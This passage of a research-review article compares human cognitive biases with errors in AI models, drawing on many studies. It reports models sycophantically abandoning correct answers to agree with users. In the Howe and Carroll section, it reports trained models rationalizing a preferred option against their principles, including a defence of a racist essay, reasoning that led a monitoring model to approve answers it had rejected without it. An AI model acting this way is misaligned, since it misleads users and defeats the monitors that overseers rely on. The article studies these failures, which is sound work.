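A second method worked much better. Before giving a final answer, the model had to write down what the user was suggesting, what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and what it would answer if it ignored the user. It also saw ten worked examples. For the most confident remarks, Claude Opus's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02 and Llama's from 0.56 to 0.06. Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to genuine evidence.

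It isn't clear how much of this came from imagining the opposite, because the models had been limited to a one-word answer before, and having room to reason may have helped by itself. The method also made Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user, lean further. Disagreeing with users because they hold an opinion is the same kind of mistake as agreeing with them for that reason.

### Would people call it sycophancy?

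Batzner and colleagues object that none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed measured whether people found the model's behaviour sycophantic. The word "sycophancy" describes insincere flattery to gain an advantage, which assumes a motive and someone to be flattered. They suggest that researchers who don't measure people's perceptions should use a term like "agreeableness bias" instead.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) partly answers the objection with a questionnaire built on how people rate conversations between chatbots and other users. But it notes that sycophancy may look like appropriate agreement to people who think their own statements make sense. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants who worked with both a very sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one couldn't tell the two apart.

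The objection is reasonable for validation, where there is no correct answer to check against and some people want reassurance. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy were positive about it. The objection is much weaker when a model abandons a correct answer. That is an error whether or not the user notices, and it probably does the most harm when they don't.

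### People who go along with others

Some people who went along with the group in Asch's line-matching experiment began to doubt their own eyes. Others could see that the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Fear of standing out seems to have mattered a good deal, because people conformed much less when they wrote their answers down privately. Flatterers usually have a different motive, the hope of getting something in return.

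In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. A person who behaved like this would appear to be avoiding a quarrel. But a model could learn this behavior without any wish to avoid quarrels, because the human comparisons it learns from show a stronger preference for agreeable answers when the user is less open to disagreement.

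Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, searched Google's Gemma 2 for internal counterparts of three human motives: keeping the peace out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to play a character with one of these motives. The answers were so alike that an AI judge identified the motive only 57.8% of the time. But the model's internal activity separated the three motives perfectly from the fourteenth layer on.

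This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model given three different character descriptions should have different internal activity for each. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the characters and used only the situation to create pressure, and they could still tell the types apart 96.7% of the time. But the text of a situation that threatens conflict also differs from the text of one that invites flattery, so they may have detected the kind of situation rather than the kind of motive. Removing the patterns they had found also barely changed the model's behaviour. They don't claim that the model shares the human mechanisms.

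A model can agree with someone against the evidence without feeling any wish to please them, because rewarding agreement, or training it on enough agreeable text, can produce the same behaviour. As with overconfidence, any feelings in the usual explanation are those of the people who rate the model's answers. A sycophantic answer is therefore poor evidence that a model wants approval, and a model's lack of feelings is no reason to expect honest disagreement from it. Emotion-like states may still play a part, since steering them can change how sycophantic a model is.

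The cause also affects which remedies are likely to work. Letting people answer in private reduces conformity because it removes the embarrassment of disagreeing. If a model agrees because of its training, there may be no embarrassment to remove, and developers would do better to change which answers they reward and which they give it to imitate.

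## Do AI models defend their own earlier answers?

AI models often drop a correct answer when a user objects, whereas a proud person would tend to defend it. But a model may also stick with its first answer just because it gave that answer, or write a long argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

When people make these errors, the usual explanations are pride, wishful thinking, or discomfort at having acted against their beliefs. AI models make similar errors, most of which can be explained well without feelings.

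### Confidence in the model's own answers

A chatbot receives the conversation so far as a single text, with markers showing whether the user or the assistant wrote each message. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used these markers to test whether models favour their own answers. They showed six open models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as though the model had given it, or in the user's message.

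The models were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own. The table shows the average difference in percentage points for the six open models on three benchmarks and for GPT-5.2 on one of those benchmarks.

| How the model expressed its confidence | Exam questions | Maths problems | Common misconceptions | GPT-5.2, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of "true" | 15.8 | 19.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
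| A percentage | 18.1 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 22.2 |

The models differed a lot. When asked to give their confidence as a percentage on the exam questions, the larger Qwen3 model was 35 points more confident in its own answers, while the larger Llama model was less than 2 points more confident.

A model could reasonably have some extra confidence in its own earlier answer. If it gets 75% of such questions right, its choice of B is decent evidence for B, while an unknown user's choice may be weaker evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly interpret the bias as an implicit assumption that the model wouldn't have given an answer it wasn't confident in.

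On the exam questions, that assumption was usually false. The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn, so three of the four answers attributed to the model were wrong. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they seemed to be the user's. A person might similarly defend a forged note in their own handwriting. However, the models also showed the bias on the maths problems, which had no options to insert.

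Sycophancy can't explain this result, because a mainly sycophantic model would have been more confident in the user's answers. Either pride or the assumption about the model's own answers could explain it.

Developers can reduce this problem without retraining the model by copying its answer into a user message and then asking how likely that answer is to be right. On the exam questions, this lowered the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the model expressed its confidence.

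### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model can hold on to its answer too firmly and also change it too readily when criticized. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then gave the models advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer.

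The model's first answer stayed visible in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half. A model's only record of a conversation is the text, so the replacement removed all memory of that answer, which researchers can't do with people.

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When its first answer was shown and it got no advice, it never changed that answer. The table compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence justified by Bayes' rule, in percentage points.

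| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 too high |
| Agreed with the first answer | 5 too high | 9 too high |
| Disagreed with the first answer | 30 too low | 9 too high |

Gemma became overconfident when it was shown its own answer and lost too much confidence when it was given a different one. When both happened, the errors largely cancelled out, so whether Gemma seems stubborn or easily swayed depends on its initial confidence and how reliable the critic sounds.

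Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63% (0.24 / 0.38), so it should keep its answer. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. A fall 2.6 times as large would leave it less than 40% sure, so it would switch. Gemma tended to switch even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, unless it had been at least 77% sure. When the advice agreed with its answer, it overreacted by only about 10%.

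Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for Gemma's tendency to keep its earlier answer. When they inserted a wrong answer to an easy question about even numbers, Gemma usually corrected it, so it wasn't just copying. The bias also remained when the prompt contained all the facts Gemma needed, so it wasn't just relying on the conversation over its memory. The bias disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The larger Gemma 3 model, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck with their own visible answers more than with hidden ones.

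The researchers describe this as a drive for self-consistency, and they suspect that training on human preferences made the models too sensitive to disagreement. People show a similar tendency even in tasks that give them little reason for pride. In an earlier experiment that the researchers describe, people first chose between two options for the direction a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned toward their earlier choice. One explanation is that treating a choice as settled saves the effort of keeping track of every other possibility, which a machine could also do without any feeling.

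### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

People who write an essay against their own view often come to agree with it a little more. In the 1950s, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, in which acting against your beliefs is uncomfortable and changing your mind relieves the discomfort. Under this theory, people who felt free to refuse should change their views more, because people who had no choice can blame whoever gave the order.

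Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested this on GPT-4o. In the main study of 900 conversations, GPT-4o wrote an essay supporting Vladimir Putin, opposing him, or on an unrelated topic. In some conversations, the researchers told it which essay about Putin to write. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had more of the other.

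GPT-4o then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, such as how good a leader he was. It was prompted to ignore the essay and give its true opinion, based on its broad knowledge. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | No choice | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

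GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay it wrote. It presumably knew the arguments on both sides already, so writing out one side gave it no good reason to change its rating. The gap between the ratings after the two Putin essays was 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it had one. According to Harvard, the gap with a choice was 1.5 points on the seven-point scale for overall leadership and 2 points for his impact on Russia, and essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi had similar effects.

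Most of this has a simpler explanation. A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, and praise for Putin tends to precede more praise. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may be part of the cause, and about three quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was given no choice. But they argue that earlier text can't explain why having a choice made the gap larger. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and found that differences in quality didn't explain the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they think it's most likely imitating people and say their results aren't evidence of consciousness.

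In a published reply, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first, smaller study, but sometimes the model wrote the essay and sometimes the user supplied it. The ratings moved with the essay in both cases. Unease about having written the essay can hardly explain the shift when the user supplied it.

This is good evidence that dissonance isn't needed for the basic shift. But Cummins and colleagues didn't vary choice, so they didn't test the result Lehr and colleagues considered most important. They argue instead that small changes in wording often have large, unexpected effects on models, and that the choice effect may be one of these. Researchers could test this by wording both instructions in many different ways and checking whether the difference remains.

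The letter goes too far in claiming that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Both of the earlier experiments on confidence found that it matters a good deal whether an answer appears to be the model's own. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that their new data invalidate the letter's evidence, and that they only ever claimed GPT-4o mimics dissonance.

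Another problem with calling the choice effect human-like is that people may not show it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, tested 4,898 people in 39 labs. Most of the labs asked students to write in favour of raising tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who did so became more favourable to the increase than students who wrote about something neutral, but those who had a choice changed no more than those who didn't. The choice instruction may not have made people feel free enough, as Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss in *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude*.

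GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the people in the largest experiment. This is easier to explain if GPT-4o learned the pattern from text, including text about dissonance, than if it has something like the human mechanism. Similarly, when the prompt mentioned Asch, gpt-oss-120B conformed far more than people do.

### Looking for evidence that fits

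*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. The psychologist Peter Wason studied it in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and being told whether each set followed it.

Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but this doesn't help much, because the actual rule is "any three increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would have been better because it breaks the guessed rule, so a yes would have shown that the guess was wrong. Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had run 1.79 tests that broke their guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

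Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave AI models a version of this task with new rules and up to 45 tests. Every model mostly proposed numbers that fitted its current guess. GPT-4o's ratio of tests that didn't fit its guess to tests that did was 0.25, and it found the rule in 11% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was 0.66, and it found the rule in 73%. Models with higher ratios generally did better, but other things mattered too. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

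Testing numbers that fit a guess can show that the guess is wrong. If the real rule had been "even numbers going up by two, all below 10", then 8, 10, 12 would have got a no, showing that the guess was too broad. The strategy works poorly when the real rule is broader than the guess, as in Wason's experiment and most of these games. A player who doesn't know which situation they're in could use it out of habit, without being attached to the guess. Prompts that encouraged the models to look for counterexamples also raised the average success rate of the six models with reasoning turned on from 42% to 56%.

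People can also favour their own side when they weigh evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer and about the right weight to advice that supported it. So a model can search for evidence in a one-sided way without favouring its own side when it weighs that evidence.

### Reasoning toward a conclusion chosen in advance

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes between wanting to reach an accurate conclusion and wanting to reach a particular one. People who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those most likely to produce it. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

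AI models don't automatically react to the things that cause motivated reasoning in people. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political studies. In one study, people agreed more with their party's position on an energy law if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. The models' answers didn't follow the human pattern closely in any study. The strongest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one study. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of some comparisons.

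This is weak evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning, because the researchers didn't assign them a political party in the main experiment, and a person with no party wouldn't have been motivated to defend one either. Earlier research that Pate and colleagues cite found behaviour closer to human motivated reasoning when the prompt gave the model a political identity or another persona.

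In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) gave copies of Llama 3 8B a preference to defend by rewarding them in training for recommending one kind of option, such as a safe choice over a risky one. They then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite and asked it to reason through them before answering.

As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to support the option they had been rewarded for. Models argued for safe or risky options depending on which they had been trained to prefer, so the merits of the options can't explain both sets of arguments. In another version, a model trained to comply with harmful requests argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. A small monitoring model sometimes approved answers when it saw them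 with such reasoning, after rejecting the same answers without it.

Another AI model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores were within one point of a human rater's in 46 of 50 cases, so the judge is probably not the main problem. The prompt is a bigger concern, because in most tests the model had to give its view of the correct answer before reasoning about the principles. This encourages a model to defend what it has just written, much as Gemma defended its visible answers. Without that step, motivated reasoning still usually became more common with training, but less steadily.

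A written argument can't show whether the model had settled on its conclusion beforehand. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looked for evidence of this in a model's internal activity. The prompt contained a hint at an answer, and the model sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. A simple classifier that used the internal activity could predict when this would happen before the model had written any reasoning, about as well as GPT-5-nano could detect it from the complete reasoning. But it isn't known which features the classifier relied on, or whether they cause the behaviour.

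If a motive is whatever steers reasoning toward a particular conclusion, a goal learned in training can act as one without being felt. Llama's training made it favour an option and its reasoning then justified that option, which matches the two main parts of Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. A simpler possibility is that Llama had only learned to give a certain kind of answer, and then wrote reasons to match it. Researchers could test between these explanations by preventing the model from using its usual arguments and checking whether it searches for new ones, as a person with a motive would.

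Even if Llama's learned preference works like a motive, it would have to be removed differently from most human motives. An investor who sells her shares in a company may judge it more fairly afterward, because she no longer needs it to do well. Llama had no stake in whether anyone took the risky option, so its developers would probably have to train the preference out of it.

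## Where do the errors come from, if not from feeling?

Llama 3 8B learned to favour risky options because researchers rewarded it for choosing them. Nobody tried to teach GPT-3.5 the conjunction fallacy, so that error must have another source. Such errors have four main explanations, none of which involves feeling.

| Explanation | How it would work | What researchers should find if it's right |
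|---|---|---|
| Human text | People's mistakes are in the training text, and pretraining rewards matching that text | Errors that begin in pretraining and lean the same way as people's |
| Post-training | Raters prefer answers that contain human errors, or the example answers contain them | Errors that appear or grow in post-training and change with its data |
| Likely text | A model trained to predict text leans toward familiar answers | Errors where the right answer is unusual, including errors people don't make |
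| Limited resources | Any learner short of data or computing power has to take shortcuts | Similar errors in systems that never learned from human language |

More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same error. Huang and colleagues, for example, start from the idea that human text carries human biases, but they put biases caused by preference training in a separate group.

### Before and after post-training

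Post-training can add errors. Preference training can make a model more sycophantic, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. To see whether post-training also adds the classic biases, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their post-trained versions on the decoy effect, belief bias and the *certainty effect*, a tendency to overvalue sure things.

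Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. But if both probabilities are a quarter as large, most people prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. This switch violates expected utility theory, under which dividing both probabilities by four can't change which option is better.

As in other paired-prompt tests, the bias score measures how much the trigger for a bias changes the model's choices. The highest possible score here is 1.

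| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, trained on instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
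| Mistral 7B, trained on instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The base models had almost no bias, and every score in the table rose with post-training. (The decoy results were less consistent.)

However, a score near zero may only mean that the model didn't understand the question. On the decoy questions, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. When the prompt included a few unrelated sample questions, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, the base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the post-trained version's. The other base models' scores stayed low even with samples, so misunderstanding probably isn't the full explanation.

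The table also contains little evidence about human preferences. T5 and Mistral were trained only on examples of instructions and good answers, so raters' preferences can't directly explain why these models' scores rose. GPT-3.5's certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67 in the version trained on human feedback, but the two versions may differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't made public. Post-training may also remove biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) contrasts these results with those of Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that some biases of earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

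Post-training also makes a model's answers less variable, so any bias it has is easier to see. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models at judging things from other people's perspectives. The post-trained versions were more biased but much less noisy. Their average squared error was still lower, because the drop in noise outweighed the rise in bias. The paper calls this only "soft evidence" about what each stage of training does.

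### Exchanging the training data

A bias that a model acquires in pretraining might become visible only once the model can follow instructions, and it would then seem to come from post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two sources of bias.

The researchers thought it would cost too much to pretrain the same model on different text. Instead, they took two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that each model's developers had used. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random settings, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

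An OLMo model trained on Flan should resemble a T5 model trained on Flan if biases come from the instruction data, or an OLMo model trained on Tulu-2 if they come from pretraining. The researchers measured resemblance by treating each model's 32 bias scores as the coordinates of a point and calculating the distances between the points.

| How the researchers grouped the models | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
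|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Pretraining accounts for more of the bias pattern than instruction tuning does. Models with the same base were closer together by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for models with the same instruction data. A program that sorted the models into two groups using only their bias scores almost reproduced the split by base model. The same result held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

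But the table also shows that neither stage accounts for much of the difference between models. Two models with the same base were still 1.18 apart, not much less than models with different bases. Some of the remaining difference is chance, since scores varied moderately between repeats that differed only in their random settings.

A more important limitation is that the experiment can explain only why the models' biases differ. Both base models had almost no belief bias on invalid arguments, but both had substantial bias after their developers' own instruction training (0.53 for OLMo and 0.39 for T5). If any instruction data would have this effect, swapping the datasets couldn't reveal it. The experiment also didn't include training on human preferences, so it doesn't test the second explanation in its usual form.

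OLMo and T5 differ in network design as well as pretraining text, and design can also cause biases. Most language models process each piece of text using only the pieces before it. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), this makes them prone to order effects whatever text they are trained on.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) provides evidence that pretraining matters, though for social prejudices rather than errors of reasoning. It tracked biases through more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. The biases appeared very early in pretraining, and later stages changed them only slightly.

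A bias that begins in pretraining doesn't have to copy a human one. If models had all inherited the same human shortcut, their errors should lean in the same direction. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven recent models on a rule of probability that links an overall chance to its parts. For example, if there is a 50% chance of snow, and a train is late 80% of the time with snow and 20% without, its overall chance of being late must be 50%. Two models came within about 2 percentage points of the rule on average. Others made errors that persisted when the wording changed, but these had no common direction across models. The paper concludes that the errors probably come from each model's own training rather than a shared shortcut. Zhu and Griffiths had found that older models broke similar rules in the same ways as people, so the human pattern may have faded as models improved.

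### Likely answers and correct ones

AI systems also make errors that people don't, which copying people can't easily explain. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters, but 17% of the time when there were 29, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). This is probably because the number 30 is more common in ordinary text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted errors of this kind from the way developers train language models. A model trained to predict text should favor likely text, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant. One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each message has only one correct decoding, but GPT-4 produced it 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable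 string of words.

GPT-4 also did worse on rarer versions of a task. When the letters of a message were shifted by 12 places, which is no harder to decode but much less common online, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule explains why a good predictor of text would do this:

P(answer | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

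The first factor on the right measures how well the prompt fits the answer, and the second is how likely the answer is in general. Say that a model decodes imperfectly, so that the message seems to fit the correct sentence nine times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, the odds in favour of the correct one are 9/20, or 0.45. The model should therefore give it a probability of only 31% and choose the other. If the model could decode perfectly, the wrong sentence wouldn't fit at all, and it wouldn't matter how common it was. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually carry out this calculation.)

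GPT-4 is now an old model. The same group later repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that it did much better, especially on rare versions of tasks (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more working when the answer was unlikely.

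More recent models can also give a familiar answer to an unfamiliar question. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used riddles such as how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. They then removed the trick by having him ride out on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them compared with 50.5% of the originals. Models that had memorized a riddle were more likely to solve it but less likely to solve its altered version, which is strong evidence that they were recalling the original answer.

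This result helps distinguish between the explanations more than most do, because a model that had simply copied people's errors should have had trouble with the same version that people do. Still, none of the models used extended reasoning, and a question that looks like a riddle gives some reason to expect a trick. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained this way dropped from 74.8% to 41.2% accuracy when the questions changed familiar rules, such as the order of operations in arithmetic.

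People also do better when the answer is familiar. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and AI models Dutch puzzles with three clues to a single word. The correlation between how common the answer was and how often solvers found it was 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for people. So a preference for familiar answers isn't unique to systems that predict text, although it can be stronger in them.

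How common a word is doesn't fully determine what a model says. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. Only 14 categories had a most popular answer that was also the most common word any model gave. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. This is evidence against the idea that models simply repeat common words. It is weaker evidence against McCoy and colleagues' explanation, which concerns how likely an answer is as text in its context.

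*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested word frequency more directly, by removing a pattern linked to frequency from the internal activity of small models that had given wrong answers. This made the models favour rarer words but restored the right answer in at most 5.4% of cases. Familiarity seems to influence which wrong answer a model gives more than whether it finds the right one.

### Optimism without hope

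If limited resources can cause biases by themselves, systems that never learned from human language should have biases too. One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the value of its actions by trial and error.

Imagine two options that are both worth exactly 0. The program's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. The program picks the option with the higher estimate and expects to get that much. If X and Y are the two estimates, the higher one is

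max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages 0. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. The second term is half of that, so the program's estimated gain from an option worth nothing averages about 0.56. With ten such options, it would average about 1.54.

This is called *maximisation bias*. The program tends to overestimate the value of whatever it chooses, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high. For the same reason, a manager who always picks the project with the best forecast should expect to be disappointed, even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased.

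Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, makes this worse. It values an action partly by the highest estimate among the actions that could follow, so one overestimate feeds into the next. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that the errors can spread and accumulate. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) describes a simple game in which moving right ends the game and moving left leads to other positions. Neither move is worth anything, but Q-learning moves left too often in the early rounds.

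The usual remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two separate sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to value it. In the example with two worthless options, the second set's errors are unrelated to the choice, so its estimate of the chosen option is 0 on average. A person who was too hopeful might need to care less about the outcome, but this program needs only the second set of estimates. According to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), the method requires twice as much memory.

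### Confidence about unfamiliar pictures

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, can be overconfident even though they aren't trained on text. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer classifier with a 110-layer one. The five-layer classifier's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer classifier was more accurate but much too confident.

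Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right category, much as in pretraining. A large network can learn to classify almost all its training pictures correctly, and it can then reduce the penalty further by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. High confidence in a wrong answer would increase the penalty, but by this stage the network makes almost no mistakes on the training pictures. It still makes them on new pictures. During one stage of training, the large network's error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

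A classifier can also be confident about pictures that don't belong to any of its categories. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is almost unavoidable for a common type of network. Its units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Far enough from the training data, each category's score therefore rises or falls in a straight line, and the gap between the top two scores keeps growing with distance. With two categories, the confidence is

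1/(1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 1 gives 73% confidence. For an input roughly five times further out, the gap is 5 and the confidence is over 99%, although the network has learned nothing about inputs that far out.

The proof doesn't directly cover real pictures, because pixel brightness has a limit. But Hein and colleagues found the problem there too. A classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 80% confidence on photos of house numbers and 83% on random noise. When they also trained it to give low confidence on noise, its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten categories, and 26% on house numbers. Its confidence stayed at 76% on photos of other everyday objects, which look more like the training pictures.

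Later work suggests that this overconfidence depends on design choices. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra category can stop confidence in the original ones from growing without limit. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that several newer types of classifier were accurate and well calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining couldn't fully explain the improvement, so the network's design probably mattered. Calibration still tended to get worse on distorted pictures.

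### Learning from its own labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes have a model label new examples and then train it on those labels. If a classifier has seen wolves only in snow, it might label a husky in snow as a wolf with 95% confidence. A developer who keeps only labels with at least 90% confidence, hoping to remove the guesses, will keep this wrong label. Training on it makes the classifier more confident that huskies in snow are wolves, so more of these wrong labels pass the filter in the next round.

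The classifier then has a lot of evidence for its mistake, all of which it produced itself. This looks like confirmation bias, but the classifier has no attachment to its first answer. Q-learning has a similar weakness because it also learns partly from its own estimates. The developer could break the cycle by having people check some of the labels, including those the classifier assigned with high confidence.

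Learners with limited data or computing power don't always make human errors, though. *Why think step by step?* (2023) trained small language models to predict the values of related variables. When a model couldn't learn how one variable depended on another, its answers stayed close to the overall rate. People who read about the engineers and lawyers made the opposite mistake by ignoring the overall rate in favour of a useless description. These limits are a good reason to expect some shortcut, but they aren't enough to predict which one.

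### Are some biases a sensible use of limited resources?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths think many biases are what we should expect from a mind that uses its limited time and computing power well. Their approach, *resource-rational analysis*, compares a way of thinking with others the same mind could use within those limits, instead of with perfect reasoning that would take unlimited thought.

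Anchoring is a good example. Suppose someone starts from an anchor 40 units away from the right answer, each step of thought halves the distance, and a step is worth the effort only if it reduces the error by more than 3 units. The first three steps reduce the error by 20, 10 and 5 units, so they are worth taking. The fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so it's better to stop 5 units away, on the anchor's side. This person's answers will always lean toward the anchor, because correcting them further would take more effort than it's worth.

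Zhu and colleagues explain the conjunction fallacy in a similar way, since the imaginary cases that cause it can also reduce the average error. GPT-4's mistakes with the cipher follow the same pattern. When a model can't decode a message precisely, favoring ordinary sentences will usually help, because most messages are ordinary sentences.

The main objection is that this kind of explanation can be made to fit almost any error. Nobody can observe how much effort a step of thought takes, so a researcher can assume whatever amount produces the observed bias. In the anchoring example, people should take more steps and make smaller errors when accuracy matters more. But Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring. A defender could reply that the payment was too small, or that people didn't realise they had stopped too early. Either might be true, but if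 there is always a reply like this, no result could count against the theory.

McCoy and colleagues, including Griffiths, acknowledge a similar risk in explaining language models by what developers trained them to do. They cite Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 criticised other biologists for being too quick to explain every trait of an animal as an adaptation.

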